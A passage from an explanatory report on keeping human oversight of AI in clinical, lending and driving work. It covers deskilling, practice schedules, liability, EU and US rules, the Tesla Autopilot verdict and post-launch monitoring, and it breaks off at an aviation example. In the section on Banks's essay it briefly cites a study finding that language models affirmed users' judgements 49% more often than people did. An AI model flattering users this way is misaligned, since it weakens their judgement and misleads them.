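People have given up many skills without regret. Few accountants can add long columns of figures as fast as their predecessors, and nobody wants them to practise. If AI does a task better than a person and always will, the time spent keeping up the old skill could be put to better use. Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors expect doctors to lose practice as AI improves. They see this as a reason to take doctors out of some decisions, not to hold AI back.

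The usual argument for keeping skills that machines have taken over is that technology fails. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill obsolete. It resumed the teaching in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. A skill that nobody has practised for a generation is also hard to recover, since there may be no one left to teach it.

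Which side is right depends on the job. An organisation should ask whether the AI can fail or be withdrawn, whether the work can wait if that happens, and whether a person still has to check the AI's output.

| Job | If the AI stops | Does the person have to check it? | Skill to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying an airliner | Someone must take over at once | Yes | Nearly all of it |
| Colonoscopy | A procedure under way must continue, but others can wait | Yes, and the doctor must also point the camera at the right places | Finding and judging growths unaided |
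| Lending to small businesses | Most applications can wait a day or two | Yes, if officers can overrule the model | Questioning borrowers and judging what they say |
| Putting scans in order of urgency | Staff can go back to reading them in order of arrival | No, if someone audits a sample | Very little |

Checking can require as much skill as doing the work. A doctor who can't recognise a flat adenoma unaided can't tell whether the AI has missed one. An organisation that lets its staff lose such a skill should stop counting them as a safeguard.

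For a skill that people need only when the AI is off, the cost of losing it depends on how often that happens. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 8 points when it is on, and relying on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. If a clinic uses AI for 90% of its colonoscopies, the overall change is

0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 6 = +6.6 points

and the clinic comes out ahead as long as it uses AI for more than 6 / (8 + 6) = 43% of them. If the real gain over the doctors' old performance is only 2 points, because trials exaggerate it, the change at 90% use is +1.2 points and the break-even share rises to 75%. In practice the gain seems to hold up in large programmes. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports higher detection with AI in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' facilities. The averages hide the danger in jobs like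 flying, where a single failure without a capable person can kill everyone aboard.

An organisation can also lose capacity even if its staff keep their skills. In the MASAI trial, AI cut the number of mammogram readings per woman from 2.07 to 1.15. If a hospital reduced its staff to match and then lost the AI, its remaining radiologists would have to do 80% more readings to return to the old system.

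### A schedule

The intervals here are a judgement, since no study has established how often people need to practise. Airline pilots typically return to the simulator about every six months.

| When | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Take a test without AI, to give a baseline. Learn what data the system uses, what it can't detect and what it does without approval, and work through real examples of its errors. |
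| First month | Use the system with an experienced colleague available. |
| Every month | Work one session without AI and find out afterwards what they missed. |
| Every six months | Practise a failure as a team. In different sessions the AI gives a wrong answer, misses something or stops halfway through. A junior member has to raise the alarm. |
| Every year, and after a major update or long absence | Repeat the test without AI on new cases. |

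Organizations have to measure baseline performance before they introduce AI because they can't reconstruct it later. Mori and colleagues likewise recommend tracking performance before, during and after the introduction.

Feedback matters in the monthly sessions. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than most organisations would schedule. Whatever caused their detection rate to fall, this regular unassisted work did not prevent it. During practice, the AI can run in the background and show its findings at the end of each case. A loan officer can assess past applications before seeing the score and the outcome.

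If AI raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, then for every 100 colonoscopies that doctors do without it as practice, they will miss adenomas in about eight patients in whom they would have found one with AI. They can avoid this by practicing on recorded cases, or by taking a second look with the AI on before the patient leaves, though that takes longer.

Recorded cases are also better for the yearly test. A clinic would need about 330 unassisted colonoscopies to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%. That is more than many doctors would do in several years of monthly sessions. A test of 100 recorded cases with known answers takes about a day.

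The organisation should set the threshold for action before anyone takes the test. Suppose a doctor got 85 of 100 cases right before the AI arrived. A later drop to 80 could easily be due to chance, so the doctor should repeat the test with new cases. A drop of nine points or more probably reflects a real loss of skill. The doctor should then stop working without AI, except in an emergency, until extra practice has brought the score back up. If the doctor's job includes checking the AI, a colleague should check those cases in the meantime.

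Managers should also look at the average. If 20 doctors each take the test and their average falls by three points on cases no harder than the old ones, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The clinic should then schedule more unassisted practice for everyone and look for causes such as a heavier workload. If the average keeps falling, the clinic should plan to postpone procedures or send patients elsewhere when the AI is down.

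## Assigning responsibility and the power to act

A well-trained loan officer may recognise a wrong refusal and still be unable to change it. Suppose a bank makes an officer sign every refusal that its credit model recommends, and 150 arrive in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves three minutes for each. If the screen shows only a score, and reversing a refusal needs a manager's approval that usually takes a week, the signature does little more than let the bank blame the officer for wrong refusals.

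The bank can fix this by giving the officer the time, information and authority to change the decision, or by holding the manager who set the workload responsible instead. Leaving things as they are may be worse than having no officer, because customers and regulators will believe that somebody checked the decision.

### Moral crumple zones

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the person nearest to an accident can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

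One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close. The valve stuck open, but the operators took the dark light to mean it had closed. A presidential commission called the operators' actions the main reason the accident became serious, though it traced those actions partly to poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room. The public mostly remembered the operators' mistakes.

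The term "crumple zone" is easy to overuse, because people in one can also be at fault. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the test operator eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been watching television, but she did not decide to put only one person in the car or to leave the video of operators unchecked. A fair inquiry would examine what each person could have changed, starting with those who designed the job.

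### Green's case against required oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that this oversight prevents little harm. The policies assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, but experiments suggest that they usually can't. Green argued that the oversight still reassures the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame front-line staff when it fails.

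The physicians' willingness to follow planted errors in a chatbot's advice supports Green's claim that people are poor at overseeing software. The claim is weaker where the overseer has information the software lacks, as the Chinese loan officers did when they learned about a borrower's family or lawsuit. It is also hard to show that oversight leads agencies to adopt bad systems, because that requires knowing what they would have done without it.

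Green's remedy is sensible even if he overstates the problem. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. A private bank has no equivalent public review, but it can refuse to count an officer as a safeguard until the officer has caught a reasonable share of planted errors.

### Why someone should still be responsible

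If no one person is responsible for a system, each department can assume another is handling a problem, as happened with the alerts at Citigroup. Customers and patients also need to be able to reach someone who can open their file and correct it. And a person who expects to answer for a system's failures has a reason to demand enough staff and testing beforehand.

These arguments favour naming someone with power over the system, who is often not the person closest to the decision. British banking rules have taken this approach since 2016 by requiring banks to set out senior managers' responsibilities in writing. When TSB moved its accounts to a new computer platform in 2018, many customers could not use them. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised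 its supplier properly. Unlike the branch staff who faced angry customers, Abarca had the authority to demand better evidence that the platform was ready. No AI was involved, but the same rule would work for a bank that buys a credit model.

### The EU's AI Act and its postponement

The AI Act will require many organisations to give overseers real power, but these duties do not apply yet. For systems that the law classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weak requirement because AI training did little to protect the physicians.

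The user organisation, which the law calls the deployer, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. For systems such as credit scoring, it must tell people that AI is involved in decisions about them.

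Neither article mentions time. "Support" could reasonably include it, but a bank that allows three minutes per refusal could argue that it doesn't. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. That is partly true, because Article 26 lists the qualities the person needs but lets the deployer choose the person and organise the work.

Most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

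A less noticed clause may matter more to banks. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore introduce a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet either article. (The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle-approval law.)

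### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

European lenders must already follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

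SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it did not make lending decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

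The ruling closed a gap in which the bank could not explain the score and the agency was not required to. It also means that an officer's signature on a refusal does not prove that a person made the decision. A lender should be able to show that officers consider other evidence and sometimes overrule the score. The court gave no percentage, so it is unclear whether reversing 2% of low-score refusals is too few or 10% is enough.

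In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when fully automated decisions are lawful. A lender planning a new system should check the proposal's status.

### American guidance for banks and clinicians

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends naming the people responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model. It also calls for "effective challenge", or criticism from independent experts with the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The officer with 150 refusals lacks that standing and influence.

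But the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers a conventional credit model but not an AI agent that reads applications and recommends refusals. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring at the same time. It said the agencies planned to ask banks how they use AI, including agents.

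The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide which software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, so a program that marks mammograms is still a device.

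The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) dates from January 29 and replaced a version issued on January 6. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can review the advice independently.

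This makes the clinician's review a substitute for some of the FDA's own review. A hospital that installs exempt software in a clinic with ten-minute appointments should check that clinicians have time to do their review.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the mismatch more directly than any of these rules. Once a regulator has authorised a car as self-driving, a company is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. If the car needs that person to take over, it must warn them and give them enough time to respond. They become responsible for the driving again only after that time has passed. A licensed operator has to oversee the journey if the car has no user-in-charge.

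The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with smaller passenger pilots from spring 2026.

Compensation follows a separate 2018 rule. If an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. That seems better than making the victim sue three companies to find out whether a sensor, a software update or a remote assistant caused the crash.

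None of this protects a driver who uses a driver-assistance system such as Autopilot, because such a system is not self-driving under the Act.

### Who pays in each sector

The details vary by country, but the broad pattern is fairly stable:

| | Person closest to the decision | Organisation using the AI | Maker of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical advice | A clinician is liable if careless treatment causes harm | A hospital usually pays for its employees' negligence, and for its own failures in choosing or running the system | Liable if a defective product causes injury |
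| Lending | An officer rarely owes the applicant anything personally | The lender has the legal duties and pays | Usually answers to the lender under their contract, though SCHUFA shows that a credit agency can have direct duties |
| Driver assistance | The driver is usually the main defendant | Usually none | Liable if a defect contributed to the crash |
| Driverless taxi | A passenger is not responsible for the driving | The operator is usually the first target of a claim | Liable for defects, and often the same company as the operator |

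Apart from drivers, clinicians are the most exposed of these people, and following the AI can look safer to them. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, people acting as jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. This gives radiologists a reason to accept a doubtful flag even when it means a needless biopsy. A hospital can reduce the pressure by agreeing in advance to defend clinicians who record a sound reason for rejecting the AI's advice.

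The EU is making it easier to sue the makers of AI. Its new product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, so it may help a patient whose cancer the software missed, but it won't help someone whose house purchase fell through because of a wrong credit score.

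### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla's strategy in such cases has been to blame the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That strategy worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla. Benavides and Angulo had not been driving, so their lawyers did not need to defend the driver, McGee, who had already settled with them. The lawyers argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had released it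 before it was safe.

Tesla had a fair case too. McGee had taken his eyes off the road, and Tesla argued that he was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that this was the first federal jury verdict on such a crash, and that Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn it. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

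Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the case was still pending in August 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to reverse the verdict, order a new trial, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the limit is based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

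In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group argues that punitive damages have no basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This confuses how much of the harm a company caused with whether it behaved recklessly. A company can cause a third of the harm through recklessness, or all of it through an honest mistake. Tesla makes a more relevant argument, that its conduct did not meet Florida's standard of reckless disregard for human life.

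The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises a different objection, that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. Companies do need to know what the law expects before they design a car. But if common practice set the limit of a carmaker's duty, every company could keep weak driver monitoring as long as its competitors did the same. McGee could have prevented this crash by watching the road, but only Tesla could change how every Autopilot car responds to a driver who looks away.

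Dividing responsibility in this way avoids a moral crumple zone without excusing the driver. But this was one jury's verdict under one state's law, and it took more than six years. A hospital or a robotaxi operator should not rely on a court to decide afterwards who was responsible for what.

### Whether junior staff can disagree

People with formal authority to override a system may not use it. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues arranged for a stranger who claimed to be a doctor to phone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. All but one were on their way to give the drug when the researchers stopped them. Rank and Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977, but used a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 nurses followed the order.

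Talking to colleagues probably helped, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to isolate its effect. It is also central to *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026), an essay that draws on sociology. Banks argues that good oversight depends more on relationships among people than on the person and the machine, which are the focus of laws such as Article 14. These relationships include those between colleagues, between users and developers, and between professionals and the people affected by their decisions.

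Banks worries that a confident score or a fluent answer will make professionals less likely to consult one another and less used to criticism. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. This is more of a concern for a doctor who discusses cases with a chatbot than for a loan officer who reads a credit score, which gives no opinion of the officer's judgement. The essay offers a theory and does not test whether better relationships help people catch more errors, but its practical advice is inexpensive to follow. It recommends giving reviewers time to discuss doubtful cases and a way to reach someone who can change the model.

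Staff also need to know what will happen if they stop the system and are wrong. Suppose stopping a lending model for an afternoon costs a bank €20,000 and letting a real fault continue would cost €1 million. The bank should want an officer to stop the model if the chance of a real fault is above 2% (€20,000 / €1,000,000).

The officer may see it differently, because a needless stop would be that officer's mistake alone, while a fault that everyone missed would be a shared embarrassment. Suppose the officer expects a reprimand for a needless stop and one four times as bad for ignoring a real fault. If the chance of a fault is p, stopping is better for the officer only if 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 20%. Between 2% and 20%, the bank wants the model stopped, but the officer has a reason to keep quiet.

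The bank can close this gap by promising not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, and by keeping the promise after an expensive false alarm. A senior manager should answer for the cost of the delay and decide when to restart. The officer should have to explain what looked wrong but not prove that it was.

### Unclear responsibilities in European hospitals

Hospitals often have trouble saying who is responsible even for getting an AI system to work. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 55 clinicians, managers, developers and others involved in health care in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. Legal, IT security and data protection departments could each hold up a project, but it was not always clear who was accountable for the whole. People in the same hospital sometimes had different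 ideas of how it bought and introduced AI. One radiologist described a constant exchange between purchasing, IT, suppliers and doctors about "who needs to do what until it works".

Hospitals also left doctors out of early decisions to protect their time, and ended up with products that didn't suit the work. When companies did invite doctors, a senior physician often came instead of someone from the emergency room who would use the system every day. The people with the most practical knowledge had little say in a system whose errors they would later have to catch.

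The formal analysis covers only the 16 interviews from Rostock, Germany. Partners elsewhere compared the results with their own notes, so the study can't show how common these problems are in each country. The interviews also focused mainly on introducing AI rather than on what happens after it harms someone. But a hospital that doesn't know who is in charge of installing a system is unlikely to know who should stop it.

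Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who moved my scan?* that "deployer" in the law can mean a hospital or an individual clinician, and they call for a clearer distinction. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people, which suggests that the hospital is the deployer when it employs the clinician. A doctor who runs a small practice might be both deployer and overseer.

### A responsibility chart for a credit refusal

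An organisation can settle most of these questions on one page before it starts using a system. The chart below is for an invented European bank whose model has recommended refusing a €20,000 personal loan. A real chart would give a name, a deputy and a phone number for each role. The time limits are suggestions, not legal deadlines.

| Power | Who has it | What they need | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
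| Decide | The loan officer handling the application | The score, the main reasons for it, a list of the model's inputs, and 30 minutes with the applicant | Two working days |
| Override | The same officer near the approval threshold, and a second officer further from it | Evidence that the model lacks, or an error in its data | The same two days |
| Stop | Any loan officer can suspend the model's recommendations. Only the head of model risk can restart them | A stop button, a manual process to fall back on, and protection from punishment for an honest mistake | Stop at once, and review the stop within one day |
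| Investigate | A reviewer outside the lending department who did not handle the application | The full file, the data and model version used, and access to the supplier | Ten working days |
| Compensate | The head of complaints up to €5,000, and a senior committee above that. The bank pays | The reviewer's findings and evidence of the applicant's loss | Thirty days after the findings |

The head of lending answers for the first two rows because they set the officers' workload. If officers have only three minutes per application, the head of lending has to explain why. The refusal letter should give the main reasons and tell the applicant how to reach the reviewer. In the United States, a lender must generally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application and either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. Saying only that the applicant failed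 to reach the required score is not enough.

Suppose an officer finds that the model has treated a debt as unpaid although the applicant repaid it last year. The officer corrects the record and approves the loan. When the same error occurs with another applicant the next day, the officer presses the stop button. The reviewer finds that a faulty data feed has affected 60 refusals in three weeks.

One of those 60 people borrowed €20,000 elsewhere at 9% interest instead of the bank's 6%. Over four years, the monthly payment is €498 instead of €470, so the mistake costs the borrower about €1,340. The head of complaints can approve that amount without going to the committee. The bank can try to recover it from the data supplier later, but the borrower should not have to wait for that dispute to end.

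The bank should also check that the people on the chart could handle this many cases. Reviewing 60 refusals at 45 minutes each takes 45 hours. If the reviewer has only ten hours a week, the last applicant will wait more than a month, so the bank needs at least two trained deputies to meet its ten-day limit.

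## Monitoring the team after launch and acting on what is found

Staff with the power to stop a system first need to know that something is wrong with it. A team that did well in its trial can get worse over several months without a noticeable breakdown.

### Why a good team gets worse

A model can become unsuited to its task even if nobody changes it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment, coding systems and data from other systems as possible causes. A bank may have to use its credit model in a recession unlike anything in the training data. Suppliers also release new versions, which may be better on average but make mistakes that staff haven't learned to look for. Staff who took the introductory course leave, and their replacements pick up colleagues' shortcuts.

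*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites models whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.70 after deployment. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a patient with a condition above one without it. Such a fall may partly reflect a gap that existed before launch, because a model can perform better in its developer's tests than on ordinary patients. A hospital can distinguish that gap from a later decline only if it tested the model on its own patients before launch.

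A model can also stay in use while staff get little from it. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)* (Thai and Lum, 2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians at Singapore General Hospital, which had routinely used a model since 2023 to predict death or a long stay in intensive care after surgery. Staff thought the model could help with ambiguous cases, but they said the instructions for acting on its score were unclear, and using it had become a formality. Unclear roles and professional hierarchy weakened their sense of responsibility for it. The interviews can't show whether staff had once got more from the model, but counting how often they opened the score would not have revealed the problem.

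### How habits distort a trial's result

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects of giving people an AI. Suppose a hospital compares four groups of doctors on similar cases six months after launch. Doctors who have never used the AI get 80% right, those who start using it that day get 88%, those who have used it since launch get 83%, and those who lose access to it that day get 77%.

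| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | New users and doctors who never had the AI | 88 − 80 = +8 |
| Habituation | Six-month users and new users | 83 − 88 = −5 |
| Global | Six-month users and doctors who never had the AI | 83 − 80 = +3 |
| Skilling | Doctors who have just lost the AI and those who never had it | 77 − 80 = −3 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-day trial would find a gain of 8 points, but the gain would be only 3 after six months. If doctors instead do worse at first and improve as they learn the system, a short trial may lead the hospital to reject a useful AI.

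A longer trial doesn't necessarily solve this. Many trials randomise cases rather than people, so the same doctor has the AI for some cases and not for others. That doctor gets less exposure to the AI than they would after a full launch. Wang and Baiocchi calculated the resulting error under simple assumptions about how habits form. If doctors agree with the AI more often the more they have used it, a long trial misestimates the global effect by

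−(1 − p)(2A − 1)β

where p is the share of cases with the AI, A is the AI's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and β is how much constant use raises a doctor's chance of agreeing with it. With p = 0.5, A = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the error is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, so the trial understates the benefit by 8 points. (The habit helps here because the formula assumes that doctors become equally readier to accept right and wrong advice, and the AI is usually right.)

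Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. If doctors trust the AI less each time they see it make a mistake, they lose less trust during the trial than in full use, because they see fewer mistakes. With an AI that is 75% accurate and a habit of the same strength, the trial overstates the benefit by 1.25 points.

These assumptions are deliberately simple, and real doctors may develop both habits. But most researchers ignore the problem. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over time. The MASAI trial of mammography randomised women, so the same radiologists could read scans for both groups. The two studies at Penda Health avoided this error by randomising clinicians.

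Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects with a design in which some people always have the AI, some never do, and the rest either gain it or lose it at staggered dates. In their simulations of growing agreement with the AI, the design needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising cases did when β was 0.1, and more than about 175 when β was 0.2. For smaller trials, they suggest assigning each person to work either with or without the AI throughout.

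Even a department of 30 radiologists can learn from staggering its launch. If ten start using the AI in January, ten in April and ten in July, the hospital can compare the new users in July with the January group, who by then have had it for six months. The comparison costs almost nothing, but with ten people in each group, only a large difference would be convincing.

### A monitoring plan in four stages

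The plan below is for an invented hospital whose supplier promises 90% accuracy on chest X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, describes a similar sequence in which a tool advances only after meeting the previous stage's requirements. The thresholds in the plan are illustrative. Researchers still need to establish which measures should trigger action, according to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*.

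| Stage | AI alone | People alone | Team | Threshold for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, two months | Accuracy on live scans, and the share it cannot read | Accuracy on the same scans | Not yet measurable | Do not release the AI if it is less than 87% accurate or cannot read more than 5% of scans |
| Limited release, six months | Accuracy at each site and for each main group of patients | Accuracy and time per scan of radiologists without the AI | Accuracy and time per scan of radiologists with it | Do not extend the release unless the team beats the comparison group by at least 2 points |
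| Full use | Accuracy on a random monthly sample | A yearly test without AI | Override rate, errors found by blind second review, and harm to patients | Investigate if the override rate halves or doubles in a quarter, or if a review of 100 accepted cases finds four or more errors |
| Review, every year and after each update | Old and new versions on the same recent scans | Test results compared with those from before launch | Accuracy, cost and patients' outcomes compared with the limited release | Return to limited release if the team has lost half of its original gain |

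The hospital has to set each threshold to suit the sample size. An AI that is really 90% accurate will score below 87% about 7% of the time on a sample of 200 scans, but only about once in 1,000 times on 1,000 scans. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If managers check ten measures every month, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by chance, they will get about six false alarms a year and may start to ignore them. Crossing most thresholds should therefore start an investigation rather than stop the system.

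*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital, on one generation of equipment or in one group of patients. If a new scanner cuts the AI's accuracy from 90% to 70% at one of ten equally busy sites, overall accuracy falls only to 88%, which is still above the threshold.

"People alone" becomes hard to measure after the full launch because everyone has used the AI. Switching it off on some days would exaggerate its benefit, as the Polish colonoscopy researchers warned. In the example above, the gain would look like 6 points (83 − 77) instead of 3. The hospital therefore needs its unaided scores from before launch. If monitoring suggests the benefit has disappeared, the hospital can run a new randomised comparison, as *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* recommends.

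### What a falling override rate means

Suppose the radiologists overrode the AI on 12% of scans at launch and override it on 3% a year later. The AI may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped checking it. The numbers below, per 100 scans, fit either explanation:

| | At launch | Later, if the AI improved | Later, if people check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong answers | 10 | 3 | 10 |
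| Wrong answers overridden | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Right answers overridden | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Override rate | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Team's errors | 6 | 2 | 9 |

Reviewing the cases that radiologists accepted could help show whether the AI improved or people are checking less. About 1% of the accepted answers (1 of 97) are wrong if the AI improved, compared with about 8% (8 of 97) if people check less. Reviewing the overrides would not help, because two-thirds of them are justified in every column.

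A hospital can draw a random sample of cases in which the radiologist accepted the AI's answer and have a second radiologist read them without seeing the AI's answer or the first radiologist's decision, so that neither anchors the second reading.

One hundred cases are enough to detect a difference this large. If the hospital finds four or more errors, it concludes that people are checking less. It will wrongly reach that conclusion about 2% of the time if the AI has improved, and miss the problem about 3% of the time if people are checking less.

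This assumes the hospital can establish the right answer. A second reader who is wrong on 5% of cases will disagree with the accepted answer in about 6% of cases if the AI improved and 12% if people check less. The hospital then needs about 200 cases for a 95% chance of reaching the right conclusion either way. A better use of time is to have a senior radiologist settle the six to twelve disagreements in the original 100.

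Smaller changes take much more work to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that errors in accepted cases have doubled from 2% to 4%, the hospital would need to review roughly 900 cases at launch and another 900 later. It can spread these reviews over a year and include extra cases of the most dangerous kinds, as long as it corrects for the extra cases when it calculates the average error rate.

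A low error rate in the sample could also mean that the cases have become easier, so the hospital should check whether the patients or referral rules have changed. The hospital can learn even less from the level of the override rate. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found only four studies that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, and the rates ranged from 12% to 38%. Penda's "left in red" rate was more useful because the clinic also had physicians' judgements of which alerts were right.

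### The review of 12 deployments

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, though nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil's short article does not name the review or its authors, or explain how they chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

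None of the 12 papers describes continuing oversight, but that doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". The conclusion depends almost entirely on how often researchers write about oversight when they have it. Suppose half of the projects had continuing oversight, but papers about those projects mentioned it only a quarter of the time. Each paper would then have a 12.5% chance of describing it, and the chance that none of the 12 did would be 20% (0.875¹²). If papers about those projects always mentioned it, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000.

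Researchers may have little reason to describe oversight after launch, since a paper on building or testing a model may come out before there is much to describe. Evans (2026) notes that reporting guidelines can become a substitute for guidance on method where none exists. If a guideline doesn't cover oversight after launch, researchers may leave it out of the paper, and perhaps out of the project.

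El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies and likewise found little direct evidence from live monitoring, most of it from rich countries and much of it from radiology. They did not systematically search hospitals' own reports, where routine monitoring is more likely to appear. At least one project has published a formal system. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) combines experiments, clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking for an AI agent built into a hospital's records. It also cites a review of 35 governance frameworks, though the field has few tested examples.

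The 12 studies don't discuss continuing oversight, so a hospital can't learn from them how to run it or whether it works. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives better evidence of a gap in practice, reporting that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess their AI's accuracy.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

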